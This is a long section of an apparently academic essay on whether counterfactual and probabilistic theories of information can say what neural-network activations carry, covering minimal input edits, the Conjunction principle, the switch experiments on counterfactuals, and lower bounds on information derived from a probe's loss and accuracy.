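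The counterfactual theory gives the same answer for both players because it ignores what they know. It depends on whether the conditional "if the peanut had not been under shell 4, shell 3 would not have been empty" is true. The conditional holds if the peanut would then have been under shell 3, and fails if it might have been under shell 1 or 2. Scarantino, in *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008), argues that shells 1 and 2 are ordinary alternative locations for the peanut, so the theory misses a genuine case of information transmission. He adds that Cohen and Meskin never say what would make the conditional true or false, or how one could find out. Shells 1 and 2 are in fact empty, but so is shell 3, and the game provides no reason to hold one of these facts fixed rather than the other when evaluating the conditional.

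Cohen and Meskin had discussed the game in 2006. They said that even if both players receive the same information from shell 3, the first also received information from shells 1 and 2, and her knowledge depends partly on that. We can extend their point by treating the signal as the combined event that shells 1, 2 and 3 are all empty. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it would have been under one of the others, and the combined event would not have occurred, whichever shell it was. Only the first player has observed this combined event.

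This seems a good answer to the objection that the theory misses the transmission altogether. But the theory gives up Dretske's way of saying what shell 3 contributed *on its own*, given what the first player already knew. Researchers who use probes lose something similar. On Dretske's definition, if a dataset contains only past and present tense sentences, an activation that rules out the present tense can carry the information that the sentence is past. On the counterfactual theory it may not, because "She will walk home" is a near variant of "She walked home" even if the dataset doesn't include it.

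### Why an exact activation carries everything

Applying Cohen and Meskin's definition to activations means deriving consequences they didn't draw, since they were not writing about neural networks. An obvious first choice for the signal is the exact activation, meaning every number in the vector.

Suppose distinct inputs always give distinct activations, as distinct prompts appear to do in language models. "She walked home" produces some vector *a*. If the sentence had not been in the past tense, it would have been a different sentence and produced a different vector, so *a* carries the information that the sentence is in the past tense. But the same reasoning works for any property the sentence has and could have lacked. For example, the sentence has thirteen letters, which is a prime number. If the number of letters had not been prime, the sentence and its vector would have been different,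 so *a* also carries the information that the number is prime. The activations of a network with random weights would carry the same information, as long as distinct inputs gave distinct activations, and so would the raw text.

So this definition, like Dretske's, needs a coarser signal, such as the activation lying in the region that a probe classifies as "past". The conditional is then informative, because the activation for "She walks home" might or might not lie in that region.

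Coarseness alone isn't enough, however. A region can be a tiny ball around *a* that excludes the activation of every near variant, and an activation carries as many facts by lying in that ball as the exact vector does. This follows from the principle that adding detail to a signal never loses information, so an activation in a smaller region carries everything it carries by lying in a larger region that contains it. Someone who can draw the region freely around a chosen sentence's activation can therefore make the activation carry whatever they like.

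A researcher can prevent this by fixing the region in advance, without using the sentence she will test. She can do so by training a probe on other sentences, but the region then depends on which sentences she chose. The probe therefore reintroduces the reference distribution, which the counterfactual theory seemed not to need.

### Editing the input

With the region fixed, the definition suggests an experiment. The researcher trains a tense probe and freezes it. She then takes new past-tense sentences that the probe classifies correctly, edits each one as little as possible so that it is no longer past, runs the model again, and records whether the probe changes its answer. If *n* is the number of sentences and R the region for "past", her result is

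flip rate = (number of edited sentences whose activations fall outside R) / *n*.

If 430 of 500 sentences flip, the rate is 86%, with a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points. On the counterfactual theory, the activations for those 430 sentences carried the information that the sentence was in the past tense, and the activations for the other 70 didn't. When several edits are equally small, an activation counts as carrying the information only if every one of them moves it out of the region. The theory gives a yes or no for each input, and degrees come from counting how many inputs get a yes.

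The researcher can't estimate the flip rate from labelled text, because such text rarely pairs a sentence like "She walked home" with its present-tense version. More generally, as Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover mention in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, one usually cannot estimate counterfactual measures from passively observed data.

She should also make edits that keep the tense, such as "He walked home". A region drawn tightly around one activation will flip under almost any edit, so it scores perfectly on the edits that remove the past tense, but it flips just as often when the tense stays the same. Cohen and Meskin's definition doesn't include this second rate, since it concerns only what happens when the fact is absent. Without it, though, a high flip rate may only mean that the region is small.

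An activation sometimes fails to flip because of redundancy. Cohen and Meskin discuss a thermometer that correctly reads 70°F, with an angel ready to set it to 70°F if the room were at another temperature. The reading doesn't carry the information that the room is at 70°F, because it would have been the same anyway. Redundant cues are common in text and can have the same effect. If a researcher changes only the verb in "Yesterday she walked home" to get "Yesterday she walks home", the word "yesterday" may keep the activation in the region. If it does, then by the counterfactual definition the original activation didn't carry the information that the sentence was in the past tense, even if "walked" put it there.

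### The case of text length

The counterfactual theory looks strongest when a probe has picked up an accidental correlation. Suppose that an activation encodes only whether a film review is longer than forty words, and that in a certain dataset hostile reviews tend to be long:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 475 | 25 |
| Friendly | 25 | 475 |

Length matches hostility in 95% of cases. Hostile and non-hostile inputs are equally common, so the entropy of hostility is 1 bit. Once we know the length, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, the entropy of a 95–5 split, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. That is more than the 0.53 bits in the earlier tense example, where the activation did respond to tense.

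Changing "awful" to "superb" and "tedious" to "gripping" in a long, hostile review keeps the number of words the same and doesn't change the activation. The same is true of every other review edited this way, so the flip rate is zero. On the counterfactual theory, none of these activations carries the information that its review is hostile. Most people who wanted to know whether a model tracks hostility would prefer this answer to 0.71 bits.

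Mutual information is also zero in a dataset where hostile and friendly reviews have the same lengths, so a defender of the measure can blame the original dataset. But to build such a dataset, one has to suspect that length is a confounder. A small edit holds length fixed, along with punctuation, topic and everything else it doesn't touch, including features nobody has thought of.

There is a similar real case in research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from prompts that people had typed to a chatbot. The benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so she selected chatbot prompts to match their lengths. The probe at layer 24 then classified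 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chatbot prompts as evaluation. With equal numbers of each, the mutual information between the probe's classification and the type of prompt is about 0.95 bits.

Matching the lengths did not control for the layout of the prompts. Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable chatbot prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the same probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting prompts in a formal academic tone, without these layouts, had almost no effect. If we compare the benchmark questions with an equal number of the reformatted prompts, the mutual information falls to about 0.01 bits.

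Devbunova doesn't discuss the counterfactual theory, but her rewritten prompts are roughly what a benchmark question would become if it were no longer an evaluation but kept its layout. Since the probe still labels nearly all of them "evaluation", an activation's being in the region the probe labels that way doesn't seem to carry the information that the prompt is an evaluation. This is an inference from her rewritten prompts to benchmark questions, which she didn't edit.

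When she trained a second probe on evaluation and ordinary prompts in both layouts, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. The model and the activations were the same, so the first probe's failure was specific to its region and is little evidence about what another region would carry. The second probe may also rely on a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the structured prompts labelled as ordinary use and none of the benchmark questions, so a probe that could recognise its style would do well on them.

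### What counts as a minimal edit?

The result for text length depends on keeping the length fixed when we imagine the review without its hostility. Hostile reviewers write more, so one could also reason that if this reviewer had not been hostile, she would have written less, and the activation would have been different. Philosophers call this backtracking, because it goes back from the supposed change to its causes and then forward to their other effects. If we allow backtracking, the activation does carry the information that the review is hostile.

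Lewis designed his semantics to exclude backtracking in ordinary contexts, but this creates a problem for a theory of information. A falling barometer seems to carry the information that a storm is coming, even though the barometer responds to the drop in air pressure that causes the storm, not to the storm itself. Without backtracking, the barometer would still have fallen if the storm had failed to arrive, so on the counterfactual theory it doesn't carry that information. Anyone who agrees with the theory's conclusion about text length has to accept this one too, or explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that pressure and storms are linked nearly everywhere, while length and hostility are linked only in some collections of reviews. But that explanation relies on correlations across populations, as the probabilistic theory does.

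Even with backtracking excluded, it isn't obvious what an edit should leave unchanged. In "The dogs were barking", the smallest change that removes the plural subject gives "The dog were barking". Most people would also change the verb, since it depends on the subject. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, reviews counterexamples to Lewis's semantics that similarly suggest that evaluating counterfactuals in general requires considering which facts are causally independent of the supposed change. The choice of what to change can decide a probe's result, since the output of a probe that reads number from the verb will flip only if the researcher also corrects "were".

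Some concepts allow several edits that seem equally small. "The acting was awful" stops being hostile if "awful" is replaced with "superb" or if "not" is added before it. A probe that responds mainly to the word "awful" changes its classification after the first edit but not the second. Edits also introduce unintended changes. Some of Devbunova's early rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had supplied along with the question. The probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with these answers included, and 94–95% after she removed them.

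Worse, some concepts don't seem to be in the text at all. Devbunova defines evaluation by the intention behind a prompt, so a student who pastes an exam question into a chatbot is not evaluating the model. The smallest change that turns an evaluation into ordinary use may therefore be a change of sender, while the prompt stays the same. The activation would then stay the same too, and under the counterfactual theory no activation could carry the information that a prompt is an evaluation. To avoid this result, one has to label prompts by something visible in them, but the label may then no longer mean "evaluation".

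Lewis accepted that the weight we give to different kinds of similarity shifts with context and interest. Scarantino treats this as a further threat to the claim that the theory is objective. Cohen and Meskin answer that context may affect how people judge a counterfactual without making its truth depend on what anyone believes, and in their 2008 reply they decline to commit to any particular semantics. A researcher who runs the experiment can't stay neutral, because she has to decide exactly what to change in each sentence. Two laboratories with the same model, probe and sentences can report different flip rates for plural subjects because only one of them corrects the verbs to match the changed subjects.

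## Does the counterfactual theory fail for conjunctions?

Dretske required a probability of 1 partly because any lower threshold violates the Conjunction principle. Demir argued in 2008 that the counterfactual theory violates it too. If he was right, a researcher could show that an activation carries the information that a sentence is in the past tense, and the information that its subject is plural, without being able to conclude that it carries the information that both are true.

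### "Neither" and "not both"

Suppose that A carries the information that B and the information that C. On the counterfactual theory, two conditionals are then true:

1. ¬B □→ ¬A (if B had not held, A would not have occurred)
2. ¬C □→ ¬A (if C had not held, A would not have occurred)

Demir asked what would have happened if neither B nor C had held. The closest situation in which both fail may be further away than the closest one in which B fails and the closest in which C fails. Conditionals 1 and 2 don't cover that more distant situation, so A might occur there. Demir concluded that A need not carry the information that B and C.

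He was right that conditionals 1 and 2 leave this case open. A true counterfactual can become false when we add to its antecedent. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg give the standard example in *Alternatives in counterfactuals* of a match that would light if it were struck, but not if it were wet and struck.

But Cohen and Meskin replied in *Counterfactuals, Probabilities, and Information* that Demir had tested the wrong conditional. A conjunction fails as soon as one of its parts fails. So the definition asks what would have happened if B and C had *not both* held, whereas Demir asked what would have happened if *neither* had. With ∧ for "and", the two conditionals are:

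- Demir's: (¬B ∧ ¬C) □→ ¬A
- the definition's: ¬(B ∧ C) □→ ¬A

The sentence "The dogs were barking" is in the past tense (B) and has a plural subject (C). Three variants lack at least one of these features: "The dogs are barking", "The dog was barking" and "The dog is barking". If we count each feature as one change, the first two variants are one change away from the original and the third is two. The definition's conditional depends only on the closest variants, which are the first two, while Demir's conditional is about the third.

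### The missing step

Showing that Demir tested the wrong conditional doesn't yet show that the right one is true. For that we need a rule that combines conditionals 1 and 2 into one conditional with a disjunctive antecedent (∨ is "or"):

if ¬B □→ ¬A and ¬C □→ ¬A, then (¬B ∨ ¬C) □→ ¬A.

Lewis's logic contains this rule, and Romoli and colleagues note that John Burgess made it an axiom in his 1981 system. The rule can be proved by considering any one of the closest situations, *w*, in which B and C don't both hold. At least one of the two fails in *w*. If B fails in *w*, it can't also fail in a closer situation, because the conjunction would fail there too, and *w* is already among the closest situations in which the conjunction fails. So *w* is among the closest situations in which B fails, and by conditional 1, A doesn't occur in it. If C fails in *w*, the same reasoning with conditional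 2 shows that A doesn't occur in *w*.

"B fails or C fails" is true in exactly the same situations as "B and C don't both hold", so we can substitute one for the other as the antecedent. If B could have failed, the conjunction could have failed too, so the new conditional isn't vacuous. B and C are both actual, so their conjunction is too. The Conjunction principle therefore holds on the standard semantics, and Demir's argument fails there.

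This also covers the case in which B and C are always both true or both false. The closest situation in which B is false is then one in which C is false too, and by conditional 1 the signal is absent there.

The proof assumes nothing about what makes one situation closer than another. Schulz also says in *The similarity approach strikes back* that the rule holds for every similarity order. Two researchers who weigh similarities differently can therefore both use the rule, as long as each uses the same ranking for all three conditionals.

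However, the principle holds only for individual inputs, not for flip rates. Suppose the probe changes its answer for 86% of sentences when an edit removes the past tense, and for 86% when an edit removes the plural subject. The share of sentences for which it changes its answer both times could be from 72% to 86%. Dretske found the same shrinkage with thresholds below 1, but here it affects a count of sentences.

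### Why simplification fails

The rule for combining conditionals doesn't work in reverse. ¬B □→ ¬A doesn't always follow from (¬B ∨ ¬C) □→ ¬A, so a signal can carry the information that B and C without carrying the information that B. Demir himself pointed this out in a later paper (2012).

Suppose a unit (one number in the activation) is on whenever a text mentions a dog, in any language, and the input is "The dog slept". The closest text that is not both in English and about a dog is presumably "The cat slept", which changes one word, rather than "Le chien dormait", which changes all of them. The unit would be off for "The cat slept", so on the counterfactual theory it carries the information that the text is in English and mentions a dog. But if the text had not been in English, it would have been "Le chien dormait", and the unit would still have been on. The unit therefore doesn't carry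 the information that the text is in English, and it would be very misleading to say that it carries the conjunction.

The same thing happens outside information theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* repeats a well-known example about Spain in the Second World War. It may well be true that Spain would have fought for the Axis if it had joined the Allies or the Axis, but it doesn't follow that Spain would have fought for the Axis if it had joined the Allies. Spain's joining the Allies was the more remote possibility, so it doesn't affect whether the claim with "or" is true.

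The signal still carries the information that one part of the conjunction holds, namely whichever part fails in the closest situations where the conjunction is false. For example, the dog unit carries the information that the text mentions a dog. If either part might have been the one to fail, because removing either is an equally small change, simplification holds for both. The encyclopedia states the general version as a restricted principle that the standard semantics supports.

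According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only way to fully restore simplification by changing the ranking of situations is to make all the relevant situations equally close. A counterfactual would then be true only if its consequent held in every relevant situation in which its antecedent held. For a theory of information, the signal could then never occur without the fact, which is very nearly Dretske's requirement of probability 1. Cohen and Meskin wanted to avoid that requirement, so they have to do without simplification.

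Dretske's own definition also violates simplification in some cases, because it excludes any fact that was already certain. If every text in the dataset is in English, then on his definition too, the dog unit carries the conjunction but not the information that the text is in English.

The counterfactual theory's failure is more harmful than that of Dretske's definition. On Dretske's definition, the receiver could always take the missing part for granted, so relying on it leads to no mistakes. If we add French texts about dogs to the dataset, the probability of English given that the unit is on falls below 1, and the unit no longer carries the conjunction. On the counterfactual theory, the unit still carries the conjunction for "The dog slept", however many French texts the dataset contains.

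A debate in epistemology concerned the same clause of Dretske's definition. Jaeger (2004) argued that the definition commits Dretske to closure, roughly the principle that if people know one thing, and know that a second follows from it, they also know the second. Dretske had rejected closure to answer the sceptic. His defenders pointed out that his account doesn't make information closed in this way. Dretske agreed that they were technically right but said this didn't help him much.

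### A unit that is on when two features agree

The dog unit responds to only one feature. The theories come apart more sharply over a unit that responds to how two features combine. Suppose that a unit is on exactly when tense and number agree in this sense:

| | Past tense | Not past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | on | off |
| Singular subject | off | on |

Suppose each of the four kinds of sentence makes up a quarter of the dataset, so the features are independent and each is present half the time. The input is again "The dogs were barking", and the unit is on.

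On Dretske's definition, the unit carries the information that the sentence either is past and has a plural subject or has neither property. It doesn't carry the information that the sentence is past, because half the sentences that turn it on are past, the same proportion as in the whole dataset. For the same reason, it doesn't carry the information that the subject is plural. It doesn't carry the conjunction either, because the conjunction's probability rises from 1/4 to only 1/2 when the unit is on, and the definition requires a probability of 1.

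On the counterfactual theory, with each feature counted as one change, the unit carries the information that the sentence is past and the information that it is plural, because "The dogs are barking" and "The dog was barking" would each have turned the unit off. By the Conjunction principle, it therefore also carries the information that the sentence is past and plural.

The unit has 0 bits of mutual information with tense and 0 bits with number, but 1 bit with the *pair* of features. Information theorists call this synergy. The four kinds of sentence are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the unit's state narrows them to two, which removes 1 bit. The pair has four values, so it differs from the yes-or-no label "past and plural", which has about 0.81 bits of entropy. The unit removes about 0.31 of those bits.

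The counterfactual theory's three yeses are hard to accept. The unit is also on for "The dog is barking", so by the same reasoning it carries the information that the sentence is *not* past and that its subject is *not* plural. The same state of the unit then carries opposite information on two inputs, and someone who could see only the unit could not tell which. A later layer that already had the subject's number from elsewhere could compute the tense, much as the first player in Dretske's peanut game could work out where the peanut was. The counterfactual theory in effect attributes that layer's information to the unit, because it holds the number fixed when it varies the tense.

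The agreement unit also breaks another seemingly harmless principle: whatever carries the information that B carries the information that B or C. The unit carries the information that the sentence is past. But if the sentence were neither past nor plural, it would be "The dog is barking", and the unit is on for that sentence. So the unit doesn't carry the information that the sentence is past or plural. Demir tested this same conditional. His argument is good, but it counts against the step from B to "B or C", not against the Conjunction principle.

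The step from B to "B or C" is valid if and only if simplification, the step from "B and C" to B, is valid. This assumes that we can swap equivalent facts and leave aside facts that could not have failed. B is equivalent to "(B or C) and B", so simplification would take us from B to "B or C". B is also equivalent to "(B and C) or B", so the step to "or" would take us from "B and C" to B.

### The two switches

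The proof of the Conjunction principle depends on the standard semantics. In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (2018), Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion tested whether ordinary speakers use "if" in that way. Their scenario has the same structure as the agreement unit. Two switches control a light, which is on whenever both are in the same position. Both are currently up, so the light is on.

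Participants saw the description with a picture and judged a sentence as true, false or indeterminate. They also judged a control sentence, that the light would be off if both switches were down, which is plainly false. The experimenters excluded the 38% of participants who got it wrong. Romoli and colleagues report these results for the rest (call the switches 1 and 2):

| Sentence | Judgments | True | False | Indeterminate |
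|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch 1 was down, the light would be off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| If switch 2 was down, the light would be off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch 1 or switch 2 was down, the light would be off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch 1 and switch 2 were not both up, the light would be off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If switch 1 and switch 2 were not both up, the light would be on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

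About two thirds accepted each of the single conditionals, but only 22% accepted the one with "not both". On the standard semantics, anyone who accepts both single conditionals is committed to it. (The percentages compare groups, so they don't show how many individuals would have accepted both and rejected the third.)

Schulz explains the result by saying that people who hear "not both up" also consider the case where both switches are down, which is Demir's "neither" case. Cohen and Meskin were right that the condition in the definition is "not both", but many speakers seem to take "not both" to allow "neither".

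Ciardelli and colleagues proposed a new semantics to fit these judgments. When we suppose something contrary to fact, we normally keep as many of the actual facts as we can. If we suppose that the switches are not both up, we can keep either switch 1 or switch 2 up, but not both. Under the standard semantics, we check each option in turn. Under the new semantics, we keep only the facts common to all the options, so we give up the positions of both switches. That leaves three cases to check, and in one of them both switches are down and the light is on, so the conditional with "not both" is false. If we suppose instead that switch 1 is down, we don't face this choice, and switch 2 stays up.

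If the counterfactual theory uses this semantics, the light carries the information that switch 1 is up and the information that switch 2 is up, but not the information that both are up. The Conjunction principle therefore fails, and Demir's conclusion is true, though his argument for it was not a good one. In a note to their reply, Cohen and Meskin left open the option of rejecting the standard semantics if that would answer one of Demir's objections. If they do, they can keep the proof only if the replacement semantics has the same rule for combining conditionals.

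### Is it the "if" or the "not"?

The judgments may reflect how people interpret "not" more than how they interpret "if". Schulz changed the scenario so that one switch was up, the other was down, and the electricity was off. She asked 51 people whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the two switches were not both up. The switches are already not both up, so the rule of Ciardelli and colleagues keeps their positions fixed and makes the sentence true. But 53% called it false and only 27% called it true. The words "not both up" seem to have made people consider the case with both switches down, even though they didn't have to give up any fact about the switches. Schulz therefore keeps the standard ranking of situations and attributes the difference to negation, which on her account raises each way the negated sentence could be false.

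Romoli and colleagues tested this with a scenario that is easier to follow. Twins Arthur and Bill both sit on the left of a see-saw, which balances if they are on opposite sides. In the first experiment, 98% of those who saw the control sentence answered it correctly. People again accepted "if Arthur or Bill were on the right" much more often than "if Arthur and Bill were not both on the left". But when the experimenters replaced "on the right" with "not on the left", people also became reluctant to accept the sentence with "or", and even the single-twin sentence "If Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced."

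The participants also chose pictures of how things would look if the antecedent were true. Only 11% included the picture of both twins on the right when the antecedent was that one twin was on the right. About half included it when the antecedent was that one twin was "not on the left", and about three quarters did for "not both on the left". In a further experiment, "not" had less effect on the same descriptions outside a counterfactual, so the difficulty of negative sentences can't be the whole explanation.

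This matters for the counterfactual theory because every conditional it uses contains "not": if B had *not* held, if C had *not* held, if B and C had *not* both held. Ciardelli and colleagues compared "down" in the single conditionals with "not both up" in the combined one. If we phrase all three with "not", the single conditionals also lose support, and the results no longer count clearly against the rule. Romoli and colleagues conclude that the rule survives, although they can't exclude exceptions to it.

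Some of the evidence counts against them. In a follow-up by Ciardelli and colleagues, 75% and 65% of participants accepted the single conditionals phrased with "not up". But those figures come from 36 and 43 people, after the experimenters excluded nearly 72% of participants for getting the control sentence wrong, so the see-saw experiments deserve more weight.

Romoli and colleagues propose that the possibilities a negated antecedent covers depend on the question under discussion. If the question is where each twin is, "Arthur is not on the left" covers two possibilities, one with Bill on the left and one with Bill on the right, and the conditional must hold for both. The same reasoning applies to the agreement unit when tense and number are both under discussion. If the sentence had not been past, its subject might have been plural or singular, and with a singular subject the unit would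 have stayed on. So on this account, the unit doesn't carry the information that the sentence is past.

| Does the agreement unit carry the information that "The dogs were barking" is ... | past? | plural? | past and plural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard semantics | yes | yes | yes |
| Ciardelli and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Romoli and colleagues, both features in question | no | no | no |
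| Dretske's definition, four kinds equally common | no | no | no |

Only the semantics of Ciardelli and colleagues breaks the Conjunction principle. In the semantics of Romoli and colleagues, as long as the same question stays under discussion, the cases to check for "not both" are exactly the cases for "not past" and "not plural" put together. The Conjunction principle and simplification therefore both hold, which is another advantage of this semantics. But whether an activation carries the information that a sentence is past now depends on which other features people happen to be asking about. Cohen and Meskin would presumably reject this dependence, because they wanted an objective theory.

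One could also say that a theory of information needn't follow ordinary speech, as Cohen and Meskin said about Dretske's appeal to it. Speakers themselves may not stand by the pattern. Schwarz marks it as odd to say together that the light would be off if either switch was down but not if the two were not both up. It would also be strange if the information a unit carries depended on whether a researcher wrote "not past or not plural" or "not both past and plural", since the two phrases describe the same sentences. So the experiment doesn't refute the counterfactual theory, but it does show that "if B and C had not both held" is not a clear instruction.

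### Testing a conjunction on a model

In *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter finds the same gap in Judea Pearl's influential semantics, which treats a counterfactual as an intervention on a causal model. Setting a switch to "down" is a clear intervention, but Pearl's semantics doesn't specify how to carry out an antecedent that can be true in several ways. "Make this sentence not both past and plural" is such an antecedent. A researcher could satisfy it by changing the tense, the number or both, so she has to say which edit she means.

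It is best to make all three and to report them separately, because different units give different patterns:

| Unit | "The dogs are barking" | "The dog was barking" | "The dog is barking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On only if past and plural | off | off | off |
| On if the two features agree | off | off | on |
| On if past | off | on | off |

If she makes only the single edits, she can't tell the agreement unit from a unit that responds to the conjunction. Making only the double edit, as Demir's conditional suggests, would let a unit that detects only the past tense pass. With ten concepts there are ten single edits but 1,023 combinations in which at least one concept is missing, so she will probably have to test a sample of the combinations and say how she chose it.

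She must also say how she measures the size of an edit. So far each feature has counted as one change. Suppose she counts changed words instead. "The dogs are barking" changes one word of the original, while "The dog was barking" and "The dog is barking" each change two. The closest sentence that is not both past and plural is then "The dogs are barking" alone, so a unit that responds only to tense counts as carrying the information that the sentence is past and plural. The dog unit raised the same problem, which arises here because the English verb changes with number as well as tense. She can guard against it by claiming that an activation carries a conjunction only if it passes the test for each part separately.

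The instruction "remove the past tense" also doesn't settle whether the subject stays plural. Suppose the sentences come from two templates, one for news reports, which are past tense and plural, and one for captions, which are neither. On what *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) calls the interventional reading, the researcher changes only the tense, so the subject stays plural and the agreement unit turns off. On the backtracking reading, the sentence would have come from the caption template, so its subject would also have been singular and the unit would have stayed on. Editing the text by hand ensures the interventional reading, but if she asks another language model for "a version that isn't a news report", she may get the backtracking one without noticing.

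## How many bits does a probe's result establish?

Because exact activations almost never repeat, researchers have to estimate the probabilities in H(Z | h) with a probe. Bad estimates can only make the information look smaller than it is, so a good enough score proves that the activations carry at least a certain number of bits.

### From a probe's loss to a lower bound

The probes described so far output yes or no, but most of them first calculate a probability for each label, and Harding defines a probe as a function that does this. Let q(z | h) be the probability that the probe assigns to label z given activation h. If z is the true label, the probe's loss on that input is −log₂ q(z | h). The loss is 0 bits if the probe gave the true label a probability of 100%, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 1%. The probe's cross-entropy is its average loss over the reference distribution.

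Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this average into two parts. If p(z | h) is the true probability of the label given the activation, then

−log₂ q(z | h) = −log₂ p(z | h) + log₂ [p(z | h) / q(z | h)].

The average of the first term on the right is H(Z | h), the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reader of the activation. The average of the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. So

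cross-entropy = H(Z | h) + the probe's own error.

The error is never negative. Suppose that sentences with a certain activation are in the past tense 90% of the time. A probe that says 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits on them, and one that says 60% has an average loss of 0.80 bits. The extra 0.33 bits are the second probe's error. Since mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z | h), it follows that

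I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

If half the sentences are in the past tense, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.35 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.65 bits about tense.

Accuracy alone also gives a lower bound. If a yes-or-no probe is right 90% of the time, we can assign 90% probability to whichever answer it gives. The loss is then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, so for a balanced concept the activations carry at least 0.53 bits. This matches the figure from the table of a thousand sentences, in which both kinds of error were equally common. At the same accuracy, the answers carry more information if one kind of error is more common than the other. For example, a probe that correctly labels every past-tense sentence but also labels one in five of the others as past is still right 90% of the time, and its answers carry about 0.61 bits.

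Overconfidence can weaken the bound from a probe's loss without affecting the bound from its accuracy. A probe that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure has an average loss of almost 1 bit, because each mistake adds about 10 bits to the total loss. Its loss establishes almost nothing, but its accuracy still establishes 0.53 bits. Both bounds are valid, so a researcher can use the larger.

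For a rare concept, even a very high accuracy may establish nothing. If 1% of inputs have the concept, H(Z) is only about 0.081 bits. A probe that always answers "absent" is right 99% of the time and carries no information. In a set of 10,000 inputs, 100 would have the concept. A probe that finds 80 of them but raises 80 false alarms makes 100 mistakes, so it is also 99% accurate, but its answers carry about 0.044 bits, more than half of H(Z). Because both probes have the same accuracy, the lower bound that accuracy gives on the information is zero.

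The same method works with more than two labels. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much information the activations of a multilingual version of BERT carry about parts of speech. For English, with 16 possible tags, the tags' entropy was 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tags, or 94% of the tags' entropy.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show that information is missing

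When a probe's loss is as high as H(Z), the bound shows only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true. The loss is the sum of two parts, and the probe's score doesn't show which is large.

Suppose one unit is on for past-tense sentences, another is on for plural subjects, and the concept is "has both features or neither". If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest loss assigns 50% to every sentence. Its average loss is 1 bit, so it establishes no information. A small neural network could classify every sentence correctly from the same two units and establish the full bit.

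Showing that information is missing requires a lower bound on H(Z | h), which means proving that no predictor of any kind could achieve a loss below that bound. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, compare such a proof to a proof that superintelligence doesn't exist, and aren't surprised that nobody can provide one. Simple signals are an exception, such as a unit with two values or a decision region that an activation is either in or out of. For these, a researcher can count cases and estimate the mutual information from above and below.

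Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on the information. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes, usually because they want to know how easy the information is to read, which is a different quantity.

### Test sets and chance

The bound uses the average loss over the whole reference distribution, which a researcher can only estimate from a sample. Loss on the training sentences can be far too low, because a flexible probe can memorise their labels. Choosing the best of many probes by their test scores also tends to make the estimate too low, though by less. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate, chose one by its loss on a separate validation set, and only then measured its loss on the test set.

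McAllester and Stratos give a standard confidence interval for the test loss. If no single loss can exceed F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the average on N test inputs. F has to be finite, so the probe must never assign a probability of zero. If it always gives each label at least 1%, F is 6.6 bits. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same formula for accuracy, with F equal to 1. For a concept known to be balanced, these are the bits that each result establishes with 95% confidence:

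| Test inputs | From a loss of 0.35 bits | From an accuracy of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 0.53 |

With 200 test sentences, the loss establishes almost nothing, because the formula allows for a few mistakes with very high loss that the sample happened to miss. Intervals based on the spread of the losses are usually much narrower, but they rely on an approximation. Both kinds of interval assume that the test sentences are independent draws from the reference distribution, so 200 sentences built from five templates provide far less evidence than 200 drawn independently.

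Most scores are less informative when the concept is rare. Yan and colleagues show that the margin for AUROC depends on how common the concept is, whereas the margin for accuracy doesn't. With 10,000 inputs and a concept present in 1% of them, their formulas give a margin of about 0.014 for accuracy and 0.14 for AUROC. Accuracy converges quickly here, but its value may establish nothing when the concept is rare.

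A permutation test only checks whether the result could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the labels to remove any real connection with the activations, then calculates the score again. She repeats this many times and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as good as the real one.

Ruling out chance matters most when a researcher tests many units at once. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, looked for single units that carry information about medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They tested 192 units at each of 24 layers against 660 diagnostic categories, which makes about 3 million pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 150,000 would pass even if no unit carried any information about the diagnoses. They therefore corrected for the number of comparisons, using the largest scores that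 arose anywhere in shuffled data. After this correction, less than 1% of the units had a significant association that was also specific to a particular diagnosis.

Passing a significance test shows that the mutual information isn't zero, but not that it is large. A probe that correctly classifies 116 of 200 balanced test sentences passes at the 5% level, but its 58% accuracy corresponds to only about 0.02 bits.

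### What one layer's result implies about another

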